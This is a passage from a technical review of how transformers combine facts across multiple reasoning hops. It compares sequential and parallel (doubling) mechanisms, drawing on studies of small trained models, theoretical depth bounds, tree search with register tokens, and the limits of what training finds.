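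Evidence from knowledge editing contradicts the small-model account, which predicts that a newly taught fact should work better in the first hop than in the second. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuned models did much worse when the new fact supplied the bridge entity than when it supplied the final answer, though the comparison used too few questions to be conclusive. Perhaps fine-tuning a pretrained model changes later layers in a way that training a small model from scratch does not. Researchers could test this by teaching a large model the same invented facts in both roles and checking which layers store them.

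## Facts supplied in the prompt, and how many layers a chain needs

Many failures to combine stored facts seem to depend on which layers store them. This problem disappears when the prompt supplies the facts, because attention can then read them in any layer. For example, a prompt might read "Ben is the father of Jack. Jack is the father of Luke. Therefore, Ben is the grandfather of". The names are arbitrary, so the model has no stored link from Ben to Luke to rely on.

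Tasks like this are simple enough that researchers can write down exact solutions and check which one a trained model uses. A sequential solution follows the chain one hop at a time, while a parallel solution joins neighbouring facts along the whole chain at once and so needs far fewer layers when the chain is long. Small transformers have learned both, and which one a model learns depends on its number of layers and its training data.

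### From guessing to looking up

In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on a bare version of this task. Each prompt contains five chains, mixed together, and ends with the starting symbol of one of them. With names instead of symbols and only two chains, a prompt might be "Ben Jack Mark Paul Jack Luke Paul John Ben". Each pair gives a parent and then a child, and the final "Ben" is the query. The answer is "Luke", because Ben's child is Jack and Jack's child is Luke. The chain from Mark to John is a distractor. The symbols change roles from prompt to prompt, so memorising pairs does not help.

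For about the first 400 training steps, the model learned only to pick one of the five possible end names at random, which doesn't require following a chain. In the last layer, the final position attends equally to all children, and each child raises its own score and lowers the scores of the parents before it. "Jack" gains as Ben's child but loses as Luke's parent. "Luke" and "John" are never parents, so their scores stay high. The model can't choose between them because this additive solution depends on each name's role but not on the question.

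After about 800 steps, accuracy suddenly rose to almost 100%. This looks like grokking, but the researchers generated new prompts for every training step, so there were no memorised answers for a better method to replace. By then, the model used what they call a sequential query:

1. In layer 1, each child copies its parent. The position of "Jack" now also contains "Ben", and the position of "Luke" contains "Jack".
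2. In layer 2, the final position, "Ben", looks for the child that has copied "Ben". It finds "Jack" and copies that name.
3. In layer 3, the final position looks for the child that has copied "Jack", finds "Luke" and outputs it.

This is a two-stage pipeline with "Jack" as the bridge entity. Skipping the MLP layers made almost no difference, so the attention layers do the computation.

To test whether the sequential query causes the jump, Guo and colleagues built a model with only three adjustable numbers, α, β and γ, for the strengths of the three steps. In simplified form:

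copy = s(α)

first hop = s(β × copy)

second hop = s(γ × copy × first hop)

Here s(u) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + M), where the constant M represents competition from other tokens. At first, the copying and the first hop are very weak, so strengthening any one of the three steps barely improves the answer. Once all three have grown a little, each makes the others more useful, and the answer improves quickly. In training, this simplified model skipped the guessing phase but still improved abruptly, at around step 1,000. That supports the view that the jump comes from the sequential query.

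### Joining the facts first

The same three-layer model could have solved the task another way. Guo and colleagues adapt a parallel solution from earlier theoretical work and call it the double induction head. (An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it.)

Layer 1 is the same as before. In layer 2, the "Luke" position, which has already copied "Jack", attends to the place where "Jack" appeared as a child and copies "Ben" from there. The "John" position copies "Mark" in the same way and at the same time. In layer 3, the final position only has to attend to the end name that has copied "Ben".

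The model therefore joins the two facts in every chain before it uses the question. This is close to parallel hops in the strong sense, because the model links "Luke" to "Ben" even when the question isn't about Ben. It still needs the bridge entity, but only to match the two facts, and the final position never contains it. Replacing "Jack" with "Paul" at the final position after layer 2 would distinguish the solutions. This should change the answer to "John" in a model that uses the sequential query, while a model that uses the double induction head has no "Jack" there to replace.

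The trained model used the sequential query. Guo and colleagues present this as a preference for the sequential solution over the double induction head, which they describe as more efficient in theory. But both need three layers for two hops, and the double induction head saves layers only on longer chains. The three-number model contains only the sequential solution, so it cannot explain the preference either.

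### Distractors in pretrained models

Guo and colleagues then tested Llama 2 7B on two-hop questions in ordinary English, with made-up names for places and species. Adding one distractor chain roughly halved the probability of the right answer, and the model gave the name at the end of the wrong chain about the same probability as the right answer. Random guessing between the two chains would produce the same result. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 7B behaved similarly with one distractor. With more distractors, Llama and Qwen favoured the right answer somewhat, but OLMo didn't.

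After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with a single distractor each, Llama 2 usually gave the right answer even with four distractors. The researchers had predicted this because a sequential query works for any number of chains. But a double induction head, which joins each chain separately, also works for any number. The researchers didn't trace the computation inside Llama 2, so the result shows that the model learned a general method but doesn't show which one.

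These are also fairly old base models. The newer models in *ImplicitHop* rarely failed on short chains when the prompt supplied the facts, so the weakness isn't universal.

### Eight hops in nine layers or five

The sequential query uses one layer to copy parents and one for each hop, so a chain of k hops takes k + 1 layers. The parallel solution can double the length of its links in each layer. Once every name has a link to the name two steps back, the next layer can combine that link with the earlier name's own two-step link to reach four steps back.

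The table shows what each solution has computed after each layer for an eight-hop chain from A to I, with the chain's facts listed in order.

| Layer | Sequential query: name at the final position | Doubling: longest links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (each child copies its parent) | 1 hop, such as A to B |
| 2 | B | 2 hops, such as A to C |
| 3 | C | 4 hops, such as A to E |
| 4 | D | 8 hops, A to I |
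| 5 | E | The final position looks up A and finds I |
| 6 | F | |
| 7 | G | |
| 8 | H | |
| 9 | I | |

Doubling the chain to 16 hops adds eight layers to the sequential solution but only one to the parallel one.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that a transformer can achieve this saving. In their task, each hop goes from a letter to its most recent earlier occurrence and then one letter to the right. In the string "baebcabebdea", the final "a" leads to the "b" after the previous "a", and that "b" leads to "c", so the two-hop answer is "c". For any k, there is a transformer that solves the k-hop version with

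⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. This gives three layers for two hops and five for eight. The transformer needs only one attention head per layer, and its vectors don't have to get longer as k increases.

The proof assumes an idealised transformer. Its numerical precision may increase slowly with prompt length, and each position may apply any function to its own vector. The only real restriction is on how positions exchange information. The theorem therefore shows that suitable weights exist in this idealised setting, but not that training would find them.

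Sanford and colleagues also give a reason to think no method could do much better. If the product of vector size and number of heads grows more slowly than k, the number of layers has to grow at least in proportion to log k. This depends on an unproven conjecture that a network of computers with limited memory, exchanging messages in rounds, needs a number of rounds proportional to log N to tell one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2. Such a network can simulate one transformer layer in a few rounds, so a much shallower transformer would contradict the conjecture.

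They then trained models with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters, mixing questions from zero to 16 hops. Each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could handle. Four layers were enough for four hops, five for eight, and six for 16. A six-layer model that does one hop per layer couldn't answer a 16-hop question, so these models must have combined hops in parallel. The models' attention patterns closely matched intermediate results of the construction in the proof.

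This doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues' result. Their model had just enough layers for either solution, so it didn't have to learn the parallel one. In Sanford and colleagues' experiment, the model couldn't answer the longer questions by resolving one hop per layer.

### Climbing a tree from several places

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found that a transformer with six layers and one attention head per layer combines sequential and parallel steps. The prompt lists the edges of a tree with 16 nodes, then names a goal, which is at the end of a branch, and the root. The model writes the path from the root to the goal one node at a time, but to choose the right branch at each fork it has to look ahead to the goal within a single forward pass. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the complete path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000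 new ones.

The model works backwards from the goal. Layer 1 joins the two ends of each edge and copies the goal to the final position. Each later layer finds the edge that leads to the current node and moves to that node's parent, so the model can climb five levels.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with one from another input that should be equivalent if the account is right. For example, if layer 4 only adds the node three levels above the goal, its attention output should be interchangeable between two trees that share this node. Such swaps preserved almost all the model's performance on paths of up to five steps. This result is stronger evidence than showing that a layer matters, because the swaps test what information the layer supplies.

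On longer paths, the account still fitted the first four layers but not the last two. The model also climbs from other nodes at the same time, using positions whose original content it no longer needs, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. If the final position holds the path from B through C to the goal, and a register token holds the path from A through E to B, the model can join the two at B and move up several levels at once.

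A simple classifier could read most of these partial paths from the register tokens after layer 4, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 93%. To test whether the model uses them, the researchers replaced the register tokens' states with those from other trees. This had no effect on paths of up to four steps, hardly any on five-step paths, and a considerable effect on longer ones. The replacement is unlikely to have simply disrupted the model in general, since it mattered only on paths where the final position can't finish the climb alone.

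This is the clearest case of parallel hops among these studies. The model builds two parts of the same path at the same time, and neither part depends on the other's result until the model joins them. The hops within each part are still sequential.

In a parallel route, the last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own. On a long path, a child without children can't be the right next step unless it is the goal, so this rule often helps when the climb is incomplete. Like the guessing rule in Guo and colleagues' model, it adds up contributions from the edges in which a node appears.

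The study covers only one small model. It uses different tokens for the same node at the start and at the end of an edge, which makes the edges easier to match. The detailed analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the bottom of the tree up. Brinkmann and colleagues say that other orders seem to produce similar mechanisms, with different register tokens.

### What training finds

Other theoretical results also show that a few layers can, in principle, handle many steps. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* (2025) studies a transformer with L layers that only matches neighbouring positions and identical tokens. The maximum number of steps depends on how the prompt arranges the facts, and ranges from the order of 2^(L−1), when they are listed in sequence, to the order of 3^(L−1). Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, construct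 a transformer that can look ahead 1 + 2^(L−3) steps with L layers, or 33 steps with eight. But their proof that training can find a search method covers only two-layer models with carefully chosen training data.

Training is difficult because getting part of a long chain right may not improve the answer. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) makes this precise for a task that applies k rearrangements of N items one after another. A transformer needs only about log k layers to represent the solution, but learning it from final answers alone takes a number of examples that grows like N to a power proportional to k. This result applies to any method that uses a realistic amount of computation and learns from averages over the data, a common idealisation of training by gradient descent. If the model instead learns one step first, then two, then four,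 it can build each longer chain by joining shorter ones it has already learned, and the number of examples grows only polynomially.

The mix of short and long questions in Sanford and colleagues' experiment may therefore have mattered. Trees also provide easy cases, because the last steps of a path require little looking ahead.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, removed the easy cases. The prompt describes a central node with several branches of equal length and names the end of one branch, and the model must name the first node on that branch. Each model trained on only one branch length. An eight-layer transformer learned to look ahead at most three steps, and adding layers didn't help. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps. GPT-5.4, which the researchers couldn't fine-tune, reached seven with a few examples in the prompt. A model only had to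 beat chance for one of the tested numbers of branches, so these limits are generous.

Some large models that had learned to look ahead five steps could look ahead up to eight without more training, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. A lack of layers can't explain this failure, because the same kind of model can do the longer computation after learning a shorter one. When the researchers taught the models to write out the path back from the goal, the models learned to solve 20-step problems in 20 training updates.

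Varied training data doesn't guarantee that a transformer will learn to search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the next step towards a goal in a network of one-way connections. The successful models kept a set of reachable nodes for every node and merged these sets from layer to layer, so the sets could double in size at each layer. Training succeeded reliably only when the data contained enough long searches and excluded cases that simple rules could solve. With eight layers, training rarely succeeded once the networks they had to search became large, and using larger models didn't help.

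The trained models often merged smaller sets than they could have. They had more layers than they needed, so they gained nothing from doubling as fast as possible. A model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could manage 13 or 14 steps but no more.

Training can also produce a mixture of a correct algorithm and a heuristic, as *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) found. In that study, models with L layers almost always recognised connections of fewer than 3^L steps and became unreliable beyond that. So even if a parallel solution provably fits into a network and the trained network answers correctly, it may not be using that solution.

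### From the prompt to the weights

The sequential solution has a direct counterpart for stored facts. Whether the model finds the bridge entity in the prompt or recalls it, the hop that uses it has to come after the hop that identifies it. The small models trained on invented facts showed the same order.

Only facts stored in the weights need a second copy in later layers, so a useful test would combine a stored fact with one supplied in the prompt. The prompt could state an invented fact about Texas, such as the name of its official cheese, and ask for the official cheese of the state containing Dallas. The model would then get the first hop, that Dallas is in Texas, from its weights and the second from the prompt. If models fail at two-hop questions mainly because later layers lack the second fact, they should do much better on these questions than on ones where both facts are stored.

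The savings from doubling are much harder to transfer to stored facts. In a prompt, every fact has its own position, so attention can join many pairs at once. Stored facts have no positions until the model recalls them, so it can't join Texas to Austin at a position until something there has brought up Texas. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* shows that for stored facts, with the vector size, precision and number of heads fixed, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to the number of hops in the worst case. The proof assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on which entity the question is about, and some sets of relations may allow solutions with few layers.

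A model could instead combine stored facts during training and keep the results in its weights, but it would then recall each answer directly from the subject. The number of answers also grows quickly with the number of hops. With 20 relations, a person has 20 facts but 400 two-hop answers and 160,000 four-hop answers, far too many to store for everyone.

The broad early recall that Liu and colleagues propose could allow some parallel joining. If the words of a question lead the model to recall several relevant facts at different positions, attention could join them much as it joins facts in a prompt. This is plausible for the Dallas question, but a question that requires a long chain often gives little indication of which facts the later hops will need.
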